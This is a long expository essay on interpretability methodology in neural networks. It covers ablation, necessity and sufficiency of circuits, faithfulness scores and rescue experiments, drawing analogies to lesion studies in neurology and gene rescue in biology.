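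A control that removes the same number of parts does not necessarily disturb the network equally. Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size as a control, and performance did not drop. But changing a median activation from 0.2 to zero is a far smaller intervention than changing a large one from 2,000 to zero. A random control also cannot distinguish a component that serves one task from one that serves all of them. Removing unit 49 would easily increase errors more than removing a random unit, because only two units in the network caused a large increase.

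### The double dissociation

Neurologists face the same difficulty with patients. A stroke that ruins one ability may have damaged tissue devoted to it, or it may have weakened the brain generally, so that the most demanding ability failed first. Neurologists address this with the double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. It requires two lesions, one that impairs ability A and spares ability B, and another that impairs B and spares A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses language as the prototype. Damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, impairs the production of speech, and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs comprehension.

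A patient with only one of these patterns might have lost a general resource that speaking uses more of than understanding does. A patient with the opposite pattern rules this out, and *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose that two scores, *C* and *D*, depend on a single process *p*, and that neither score ever falls when *p* rises. If *C* is lower after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, *p* must be lower after lesion 1. If *D* is higher after lesion 1, *p* must be higher after lesion 1. These cannot both be true, so no theory with a single process of this kind can explain a double dissociation.

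The proof excludes one kind of theory, but it does not establish that the brain has a separate module for each ability, as experiments on artificial networks have shown. *Commentary on Thomas* summarises a 1995 experiment in which David Plaut trained a network to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. Damage to those connections mainly impaired concrete words, and damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract ones. The two sets of connections contributed differently, but neither was a module for one kind of word, and random damage to either set could produce either a concrete-word or an abstract-word deficit.

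Chance alone can produce a double dissociation if there are enough lesions to choose from. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism. They argue that these were the two tails of a bell curve. Most lesions affected both abilities about equally, a few affected one more, and a few the other. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure "as an abstract principle", and that each case must be judged on its merits. Unlike a neurologist, who sees only the patients who arrive at the clinic, an experimenter can lesion a network thousands of times and report the whole distribution.

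### Six tasks and their circuits

The corresponding experiment for circuits is to ablate the circuit for one task and test the network on others. Li and Subramani did this with six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, none with more than 4 billion parameters.

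Patching every component separately on every prompt would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, the rate at which the score for the right answer changes with that activation. It averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, because the gradient at any one point can be misleadingly small. Relevance patching (RelP) computes the same product but modifies the rules for calculating the gradient.

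In the main analysis, the highest-scoring 10 per cent of components made up the circuit for a single example. The circuit for the task contained every component that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 single-example circuits. Li and Subramani set this circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 fresh examples. They then ablated a random control from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and calculated

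necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact network.

Suppose the intact network is always right. If removing the control set lowers its accuracy to 80 per cent and removing the circuit lowers it to 20 per cent, necessity is 0.6.

They also measured reuse, the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, and the specificity gap. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five circuits. They made all these measurements on heads and MLP blocks, and again on the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each model has at least 229,000 of these neurons.

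| Circuit made of | Search method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The circuits in the first row do well on reuse and necessity. The same components recur from example to example, and removing them hurts performance far more than removing random ones. But these circuits are barely specific to their task, since removing the circuit for addition harms addition hardly more than removing the circuit for science questions does. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they contain very little of what the network uses on any single example.

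The overlap between circuits explains much of this. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, but only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. The search method thus affected a circuit's contents more than the task did.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Earlier researchers had found that circuits for related tasks share many heads, and inferred that the tasks share an algorithm. The overlap between unrelated tasks weakens that inference, because the network may depend on a shared component for every task.

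The MLP blocks also undermine the random control. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a matched random set. Removing every MLP block would probably ruin most tasks, and when two ablations both leave accuracy near the floor, the gap between them must be small. The near-zero average therefore shows that these circuits describe a task poorly, but not that the network lacks specialised components. One result suggests that it has some. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit it was compared with removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition, against 25 per cent on other tasks.

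When Li and Subramani used average activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, the gaps rose only to 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for MLP blocks, so the choice of zero does not explain why the gaps are small.

Unlike the other neuron circuits, the one for indirect object identification could be ablated without changing accuracy. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which ablated features instead of neurons, suggests why. Features are directions in activation space that a separate network learns to pick out. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, making that name more than 100,000 times less likely. The recurring features seem to represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between examples.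 A circuit defined by what examples have in common can therefore omit the part that produces the answer.

These results concern circuits drawn from automated rankings that include MLP blocks. The circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads and no MLP blocks. It may be more specific to its task, but only tests on other tasks could show that.

### Artificial aphasias

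In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used neurologists' measurements as well as their reasoning. In five models of about a billion parameters each, they damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time by setting 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its weights to zero. Four of the seven kinds of matrix belong to attention and three to the MLP block. The damaged models answered 20 prompts from a written test for aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or repetition.

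Attention and MLP lesions produced symptoms about equally often (in 56.8 and 59.4 per cent of answers), but the mix of symptoms differed. MLP lesions led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off topic. Roll and colleagues treated the 21 symptom rates as coordinates and found that the average attention lesion and the average MLP lesion were 3.73 percentage points apart (confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66). The difference remained when they compared lesions that left answers of similar length (3.25 points) or with similar numbers of symptoms (4.60 points), so MLP lesions were not simply more severe.

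This is good evidence of a small average difference, about as large as the change from one level of damage to the next. A classifier that used a single lesion's symptoms to tell whether attention or an MLP block was damaged scored 55.3 per cent on models it had not seen, where guessing would score 50. The eight symptoms that differed most between the two kinds of damage were all more common after MLP damage, which is closer to a single dissociation than to a double one.

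Damaging layers at different depths came closer to producing the classic pattern. Several problems with meaning and grammar peaked after damage to early layers, while problems with word forms and fluency peaked after damage to layers just past the middle. But word-form problems appeared in only about 0.2 per cent of answers.

The controls are unusually thorough, and some of them weaken the result. In Gemma 3 1B, zeroing all the attention key matrices in the first 13 layers cut answers to about a tenth of their normal length, while zeroing the same number of weights at random did not. But 80 per cent of answers had at least one symptom after the targeted lesion, compared with 83 per cent after the random one. On open-ended prompts, repetition, stock phrases and wandering off the topic were nearly as common in the intact models as in the damaged ones, at average rates of 32.3 and 33.4 per cent.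 Much of the behaviour counted as symptoms is therefore normal for small models that always choose the most likely next word.

Roll and colleagues also replaced the deleted weights with averages and found similar results. But the average of a weight matrix is almost zero, so this hardly changes the intervention. Averaging the weights also differs from mean ablation of a component's output, which would preserve the component's usual contribution.

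Their comparison with people is evidence against treating the lesioned models as equivalent to patients. In a sample labelled by speech experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 texts from language models did. Other studies report a closer resemblance, but resemblance is weak evidence about what the damaged part does. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to random units in one layer of a model that names pictures. For 79.5 per cent of 278 people with aphasia, at least one of the 4,000 settings they tried matched the person's complete error profile. Restricting the noise to the units most involved in naming did not improve the match.

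*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) found that targeted lesions do more damage than random lesions of the same size. In an ordinary transformer, however, lesions meant to mimic Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia soon produced similarly low scores. The two kinds of lesion differed more clearly in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-blocks. Even there, they differed mainly in how fast one overall score fell, which is a difference in severity rather than a double dissociation.

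### Stating an ablation result

"Head H is necessary for the task" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the experiment. For the four large activations in LLaMA2-7B, the evidence justifies saying that the model fails on ordinary text when they are set to zero and works normally when they are set to their average, so the model depends on their presence, but they carry almost no information about the text. For the EAP-IG circuits, the evidence justifies saying that zeroing them reduces accuracy on addition more than zeroing the available controls does, and reduces accuracy on other tasks about as much. That supports calling the components important to the network, but not calling them the circuit for addition.

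Showing that certain heads determine which name GPT-2 small produces requires a more demanding experiment. The replacement values should come from matched sentences in which the other name is correct. Ablating these heads should do more damage than ablating the same number of other heads in similar layers, with a disturbance of similar size. It should also leave performance intact on a second task that is about as hard for the model, and ablating the second task's circuit should leave performance on the first intact. The conclusion then covers only the sentence templates tested.

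An ablation that does no damage supports a weaker conclusion, because the network may normally use the component but still work without it. GPT-2 small, for example, still largely works without its ordinary name movers.

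## What does it mean for a circuit to be sufficient?

A circuit can be sufficient in two senses, and it can meet either one without the other. It has stand-alone sufficiency if the behaviour survives when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. It has inducing sufficiency if activating it in an intact network produces the behaviour, just as activating the gene *eyeless* in a fly's wing produces an eye there.

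### Why neither test implies the other

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small could easily pass the second test and fail the first. Their signal steers the name movers away from "John", so copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run can change the answer to "Mary". But ablating every other head removes the name movers, so nothing copies a name into the output.

A circuit that produces the right answer in isolation may not do so in the full network. Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the logit difference whenever it is active. With everything else ablated, the difference is 3 and the answer is right. If the rest of the network contributes −5 on a different input, the total is −2 and the network gives the wrong answer, even though the circuit is fully active.

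Ablating a circuit cannot show whether it is sufficient. Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit performing one step of a task is necessary but not sufficient, because it depends on what other parts of the network compute.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four tests that differ in the prompt and in which components the experimenter changes.

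| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | The behaviour remains | Stand-alone sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Patch clean activations into the circuit | The behaviour appears | Inducing sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Patch clean activations into everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

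Both tests of sufficiency compare the result with the full network's output on the clean prompt, but the patching test is easier to pass. The patched components can influence the answer through any later component, including those outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit prevents the outside components from passing on that influence.

### The faithfulness score

The usual measure of stand-alone sufficiency is faithfulness:

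faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit alone ÷ logit difference of the full network) × 100 per cent.

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified scored 87 per cent. The full network's average logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit's was about 3.1. A score of zero means that the circuit gives the two names equal logits on average, and a negative score means that it gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

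The MLP blocks were still running, so "alone" is relative here. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) uses a similar definition for a circuit that completes syllogisms. The circuit counts as sufficient if the network keeps its performance when the output of every head outside the circuit is replaced by its average.

A score can exceed 100 per cent because some components push the output away from the right answer. Suppose the name movers contribute 5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 1.5, leaving 3.5 for the full network. A proposed circuit that omits the negative name movers has a logit difference of 5 and scores 143 per cent. It does the task better than the network, but it describes the network no more accurately than a circuit that scores 57 per cent, because both scores are 43 points from 100.

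Averaging causes a further problem, which two invented prompts can illustrate.

| | Full network | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 160% |
| Average the differences, then divide | 3.5 | 3.05 | 87% |
| Divide, then average the percentages | – | – | 117.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the preference for one name over the other across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full network's. When Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt first and then averaged, the circuit's score was substantially higher. They also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores are expected when the full network hardly prefers either name, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. But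 the wide spread among ordinary prompts is a weakness. The circuit matches the network on average partly because prompts where its preference is too strong offset prompts where it is too weak.

### How much the method matters

According to Miller and colleagues, calculating faithfulness requires six choices: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths; which replacement value to use; which token positions to ablate; whether to remove the clean signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

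They then varied some of these choices for the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating a connection affects only one of them. The score was much higher when they ablated connections instead. When they also took into account the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, even though this version of the test matches the original hypothesis best.

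Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score, as did resampling instead of using averages, although the difference from resampling was not statistically significant for connections. The score was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first, and it rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages. A circuit for completing Python documentation and one for recalling facts about athletes were similarly sensitive to such changes.

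An experiment on a network with a known circuit suggests that these differences are not just measurement error around a true score. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such transformer reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens from the input to an attention head. Replacing the connection's value with zero destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. It does not belong if the value is instead replaced with its value from another input, because positions are the same for every input and the replacement changes nothing.

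Earlier researchers judged three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against the zero-ablation circuit, which they treated as correct, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, and applied all three methods to connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". In the Mary and John example, zero ablation adds to the task because the circuit must also include whatever makes the network produce a name at all.

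Whether a circuit counts as sufficient depends on how the rest of the network is ablated, so two circuits' scores can be compared only if the methods match. Some methods are still better than others. For example, an experimenter who claims that a circuit is a set of connections should ablate connections. The dependence on method also explains why many circuits stop working under the strictest version of the test, in which everything outside the circuit contributes zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits found with patched or average activations typically fail this test. They call a subgraph that passes a "sheaf".

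### A protein model's circuit by itself

*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both kinds of test to a protein language model, and the results differed. The model, ESM2-8M, has six layers and predicts a hidden amino acid from the rest of a protein's sequence. Cells start nearly every protein with methionine. When the first position is hidden, the model usually predicts methionine, even for proteins that begin with a different amino acid.

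One study searched for a minimal circuit by zeroing the least important component, then the next, until the prediction failed. Zeroing components only at the hidden position left a circuit whose core was two attention heads. Zeroing them at every position most often left the attention in layer 6 and the MLP blocks in layers 1, 2 and 4. The MLP blocks help build the representation of a start-of-sequence marker, which the main head in layer 6 reads. The first search left the marker's processing intact, so it could not detect that the circuit needed these blocks.

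With everything else set to zero, this circuit predicted methionine at the first position in every test sequence, and more strongly than the full model does. But it also predicted methionine at 41 per cent of the later positions Jedryszek and Crook tested, where the full model never did. The circuit is therefore sufficient for predicting methionine at the start of a protein, but not for limiting that prediction to the start. A test of first positions alone would have missed this. Jedryszek and Crook argue that other circuits normally outcompete the methionine signal at later positions. The result fits that explanation, but they have not yet identified the competing circuits.

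They also tried to induce the methionine prediction. In sequences made of a single repeated amino acid, such as alanine, the model's top prediction for the first position is that same amino acid, with methionine second. They copied in the main head's activations from sequences where the model predicts methionine, but this did not change the prediction in any of the six sequences. The head is central to a circuit that works on its own, yet it could not induce the prediction here. This may be a weak test, because the methionine logit stays about constant as a chain of alanines grows, so the head was probably sending nearly the same signal before the intervention.

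Jedryszek and Crook did succeed with a different patch. They copied the head's query, which determines where the head attends, from a run with the first position hidden into runs with a later position hidden. The model then predicted methionine in 93 per cent of cases. Whether the head can induce the behaviour therefore depends on the sequence and on which part of its computation the experimenter replaces.

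### Switching a behaviour on

The eyes on the legs and wings of flies are strong evidence of inducing sufficiency because general damage can prevent an eye from forming but is very unlikely to assemble photoreceptors and hundreds of facets on a wing. *Novel small-eye allele in paired box gene 6 (Pax6)* describes a 1995 experiment in which the mouse version of the gene also produced eyes on the antennae or legs of flies, and these were faceted insect eyes. The mouse gene thus started the process, while the fly's own cells determined what kind of eye formed.

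Even this result depends on the surrounding tissue, because *eyeless* is sufficient only in some cells. *The morphogen Decapentaplegic employs a two-tier mechanism* reports that switching on *eyeless* throughout the upper half of the developing wing produced photoreceptors only near a boundary where the cells also make a signalling protein called Decapentaplegic.

A denoising patch often gives weaker evidence. If the measure is a choice between "Mary" and "John", the patch only has to make one name more likely than the other. A patch is more convincing when it produces a particular answer that random patches do not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first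 step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), saved the activations of 12 selected MLP neurons, and copied them into the run on the full question.

The model then answered "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the same procedure made the answer begin with the first-step name or place in 26 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer. The patch raised the logit of the first-step answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7. Setting selected neurons to zero instead mainly lowered the logit of the right answer. The patch therefore promoted the first-step answer as well as suppressing the right one, as a gain-of-function experiment should.

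Yavuz's second control weakens the result. Copying activations for the same 12 neurons from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer (a median of 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model). Much of the effect is therefore disruption that any mismatched values would cause, and only part of it is specific to Simba.

Steering is another gain-of-function method. The experimenter adds a chosen direction *v* to the residual stream, changing *x* to *x* + *αv*, instead of copying a component's activation from another run. The direction is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and *α* sets the strength of the change. Yavuz reports that Arora and colleagues changed a model's output by steering small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps of a task about cities, states and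 capitals.

Steering is more like overexpression than patching is, because the experimenter can make *α* as large as they like. High doses also cause problems in flies. In *Pax6 in Collembola*, researchers gave flies the corresponding gene from springtails, small relatives of insects. Some flies grew extra eyes, some looked normal, and others had deformed legs or wings or died before emerging. If steering works only at a dose well above the natural range, it shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it to do so.

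### A region that can trigger recall without being required for it

The clearest biological example of the difference between sufficiency and necessity comes from the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reviews experiments in which researchers tagged the cells there that were active while mice learned to fear a place. The tagged cells were only about 4 to 6 per cent of the region's cells, but when the researchers later activated them with light in a different setting, the mice froze, as they do when they remember a shock. Silencing the whole region left retrieval intact, although it impaired the formation of new memories.

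Activating most of the region, however, impaired recall instead of triggering it. Silencing only the 6 to 9 per cent of cells that had been active during learning also impaired recall, while silencing a similar number of other cells did not. The review does not settle why silencing a few cells did more harm than silencing the whole region, but it points to differences in how many cells the experimenters silenced, when, and for how long, and notes that other brain areas may take over.

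The pattern of activation also matters. In CA1, a neighbouring region, stimulating tagged cells 20 times a second did not bring back the memory, but stimulating them 4 times a second did. Experimenters chose the slower rate because recordings had found a similar rhythm during natural recall. A failed attempt to induce a behaviour may therefore mean only that the stimulus was wrong, and the same is true of a failed patch.

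The review distinguishes how memory *does* work from how it *can* work. It compares artificial activation to hotwiring a car, which starts the engine without using the ignition. Similarly, a successful patch or steering vector shows only that the network can produce the behavior by that route. Other evidence is needed to show that the network uses the same route on ordinary inputs. That evidence might come from recording the component's activity in unaltered runs, or from ablating the component on ordinary inputs.

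### Many circuits can be sufficient

Many different circuits in the same network may pass a test of sufficiency. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subgraph on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then described each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, about 536 such descriptions of a circuit fitted its activations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the one network.

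The count of 85 probably overstates the variety, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit. The differences between the descriptions are harder to dismiss, because they concern which intermediate steps the network computes. The median number of explanations also grew with network size, from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity accounts for some of the explanations.

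GPT-2 is too large for such a count, but two examples are enough to show that a circuit is not unique. Chen and colleagues trained a search to find a subgraph for the indirect object task, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the first subgraph's connections.

| Subgraph | Connections | Accuracy with all others at zero | Accuracy of the rest of the network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
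| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means ranking the right name above the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A and B share 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues also found a subgraph of only three connections that performs the task. None of the three was necessary, because the search still found a subgraph that worked when any one of them was forbidden.

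They conclude that GPT-2 contains many mechanisms for the task, all present in normal operation. The last column of the table complicates this reading, because the network without A fails even though it still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections B shares with A are crucial, or B works only when the rest of the network is silent. In the second case, B would show what GPT-2's parts can do in isolation rather than what they do together.

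The search may also assemble a mechanism instead of finding one. Chang and Bergen used a related method to look for parameters that predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, 0.17 per cent of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough. With the others set to zero, the subnetwork's errors correlated at 0.959 with those of a simple table of word pairs. But the same search also found such subnetworks, though less accurate ones, in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Chang and Bergen respond by showing that removing the subnetwork drastically damages the trained model. When a search has this much freedom, a claim of stand-alone sufficiency also needs a test of necessity.

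Inducing sufficiency doesn't single out one set of neurons either. Yavuz patched all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, between four and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it. This was much more common when the model initially had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. A slight preference is easy to overturn, so many different interventions can do it. Yavuz therefore treats a successful group intervention as proof that a sufficient intervention exists, not as a description of the mechanism.

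How much the rival explanations matter depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that any of them may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough for someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

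### Sufficient for which task, and how closely?

In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) study simulations of the fruit fly's nervous system based on maps of its wiring. They define a set of neurons as sufficient only relative to a simulator, a way of removing neurons, a task, a method of evaluation and a tolerated error.

They applied this to a published circuit for walking, taken from a simulation of 4,604 neurons. The circuit keeps one stimulated neuron, the 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which connect other neurons. The stimulated neuron and the motor neurons are exempt from removal, because a search could otherwise succeed by removing the neurons that define the task. The loss is the drop in a score for rhythmic activity in the motor neurons, over 32 runs with new random parameters.

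| Neurons kept | Number | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated and motor neurons only | 145 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Published circuit | 148 | 0.017 | 0.332 |
| Published circuit plus neuron 86 | 149 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

If the tolerated average loss is 0.05, the published circuit is sufficient, and removing any one of its three interneurons is as damaging as removing all three. It is also the only set of its size that the search found to pass. If the tolerance rises to 0.10, at least two other sets of 148 or 149 neurons also pass. One of them replaces an interneuron with neuron 86 and has an average loss of 0.078, so that interneuron is necessary at 0.05 but not at 0.10. If every run has to stay within 0.05, the published circuit fails and the version with neuron 86 passes.

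Changing the task also changed the circuit. Mahdavi and colleagues ran the search once for a strong average rhythm and once for a rhythm in enough of the individual motor neurons. Excluding the 145 exempt neurons, the two circuits together contained 11 distinct neurons and shared only three of them. The second circuit is smaller, as expected for an easier task, but it also includes a neuron that the first lacks.

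An equally careful claim about GPT-2 small would be that 26 heads reproduce 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name in 15 sentence templates, when the MLP blocks are left running and the other heads are set to their average outputs.

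## What would count as a rescue experiment in a neural network?

A rescue experiment, which geneticists also call complementation, tests whether a mutant's defect comes from the missing gene rather than something else. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, point out that finding the same defect in several independent mutants makes hidden mutations a less likely cause but doesn't exclude them. Returning a working copy of the gene is a stronger test because it leaves any hidden mutations in place. If the function comes back, those mutations cannot have caused the loss by themselves.

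### Rescue as a requirement

Microbiologists made rescue part of their standard of proof after Stanley Falkow published *Molecular Koch's postulates applied to microbial pathogenicity* (1988). To decide which of a microbe's genes help it cause disease, Falkow adapted the criteria Robert Koch proposed in 1884 for identifying the microbe that causes a disease. The trait in question should occur in disease-causing strains, inactivating its gene should make the microbe less virulent, and putting the gene back should restore virulence. The review *Next-generation microbiology* describes these criteria as the decades-long gold standard.

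Researchers leave out the last criterion most often. *Re-evaluation of a Neonatal Mouse Model of Infection With Enterotoxigenic Escherichia coli* discusses an older claim that a surface protein called F41 makes one strain of *E. coli* virulent. The evidence was a less virulent mutant that lacked F41. But the mutant had arisen spontaneously, so it could have had other mutations, and nobody had put the gene back. By contrast, *Evasion of IFN-γ Signaling by Francisella novicida* reports a complete test of a gene called *fopC*. Bacteria without it leaked an enzyme into the surrounding fluid and became vulnerable to an antibiotic. When the experimenters added a working copy on a small separate ring of DNA, the enzyme stayed in the cells and the resistance returned.

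Where the new copy goes affects what the rescue proves. *A Genomic Safe Haven for Mutant Complementation in Cryptococcus neoformans* (Arras, Chitty and colleagues, 2015) studies a fungus whose genes are so tightly packed that deleting one can disturb its neighbours. Returning the gene to its original site also undoes the disturbance, so the rescue would succeed even if a neighbour had caused the defect. Inserting the gene at random is no better, because protein-coding genes fill 85 per cent of the genome and the insertion will probably break one. Arras and colleagues therefore searched for a stretch of DNA with no genes in it, and found one of 1,544 base pairs where a returned gene does not disturb its neighbours. A rescue at this site restores only the deleted gene, so it is better evidence that the loss of that gene caused the defect.

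### Inactive copies, single tissues and other species

Zebrafish researchers had more trouble with side effects because they silenced genes with morpholinos. These short synthetic molecules bind to a gene's messenger RNA, the copy from which a cell makes protein, and block its use, but they can also interfere with unrelated genes. Guidelines published in 2008 therefore recommended rescue, in which the experimenter also injects a messenger RNA that produces the same protein but lacks the morpholino's binding site.

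*Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) reports that once gene editing had made mutants easy to produce, morpholinos often caused more severe defects than the corresponding mutations, even when researchers had carefully followed the earlier guidelines. The morpholinos might have had side effects, but it was also possible that the mutation had only weakened the gene, that messenger RNA from the mother had protected the embryo, or that the mutant had adapted to the loss. The new guidelines recommend injecting the morpholino into fish that already lack the gene, where any additional defect must be a side effect. They also recommend repeating any successful rescue with RNA or DNA that produces no working protein. If the embryos still improve, the protein did not cause the rescue.

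A rescue can also show where or when an animal needs a gene, if the experimenter restores the gene in only one tissue or at only one stage of development. The same logic applies to the experiment that delivered bretazenil to a single brainstem relay in mice without AgRP neurons.

A copy from another species tests which properties of the gene matter. The mouse version of *eyeless*, for example, restored the eyes of mutant flies, but the tubeworm version did not. Researchers often use human genes in this way. In *The E-cadherin/AmotL2 complex organizes actin filaments required for epithelial hexagonal packing*, they silenced a zebrafish gene and injected messenger RNA for the human version. In *A Novel TEAD2 Variant Disrupts Eye Development Resulting in Microphthalmia*, they silenced two related zebrafish genes and supplied human *TEAD2* in either its normal or its mutated form. If only the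 normal form works, the mutation has destroyed something the embryo needs.

### Undoing an ablation proves nothing

The simplest imitation of rescue in a neural network is to ablate a head and then put back its original output on the same input. With *f*(*x*; *a*) again as the network's output when *a* replaces the component's normal output *A*(*x*), the result is

*f*(*x*; *A*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

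The right-hand side is the intact network's output. The behaviour returns because the experimenter has undone the ablation, so the equation holds for every component, whatever the component does and however misleading the ablation was.

Returning a gene to its original site comes close to this, but the result could still surprise the geneticist, because there may be a harmful mutation elsewhere in the genome. In a network, the experimenter knows exactly which values changed, so a rescue has no hidden damage to rule out. The experimenter still doesn't know which part of the lost output mattered, or whether the harm came from losing that output or from the value that replaced it. To find out, the experimenter has to restore only part of what the ablation removed.

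| What the experimenter puts back | Nearest case in biology | What recovery would show |
|---|---|---|
| The same activation at every position | The gene at its original site | Nothing |
| The same activation at some token positions | The gene in one tissue or at one stage | Where in the text the network needs the component |
| One direction or subspace of the activation | A gene with only some regions intact | Which part of the output the behaviour depends on |
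| A value computed from a hypothesis | A gene from another species, or a drug | The hypothesis captures what the network needs |
| The component's activation from another prompt | A transplant from another animal | The activation carries usable information into a new context |
| An irrelevant activation of similar size | An inactive copy | The recovery is not specific |

Some experiments that go by other names are partial rescues. One example is comparing zero ablation with mean ablation, which restores a component's average output. The invented head writes 10.2 on one prompt and 9.8 on another, and zero ablation reduces the logit difference to zero. Restoring 10.2 on the first prompt brings the logit difference back to its original value of 3.57. Restoring the average, 10, brings it back up to 3.50, which is 98 per cent of the original.

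To restore a single direction, the experimenter puts back only the part of the lost output that lies along it. With *v* as a vector of length 1 in that direction, the restored value is

*a* + [*v* · (*A*(*x*) − *a*)] *v*.

If patching in only part of the output restores the behaviour, the rest of the output was not needed for it, though such a patch can also succeed through a route the network does not normally use.

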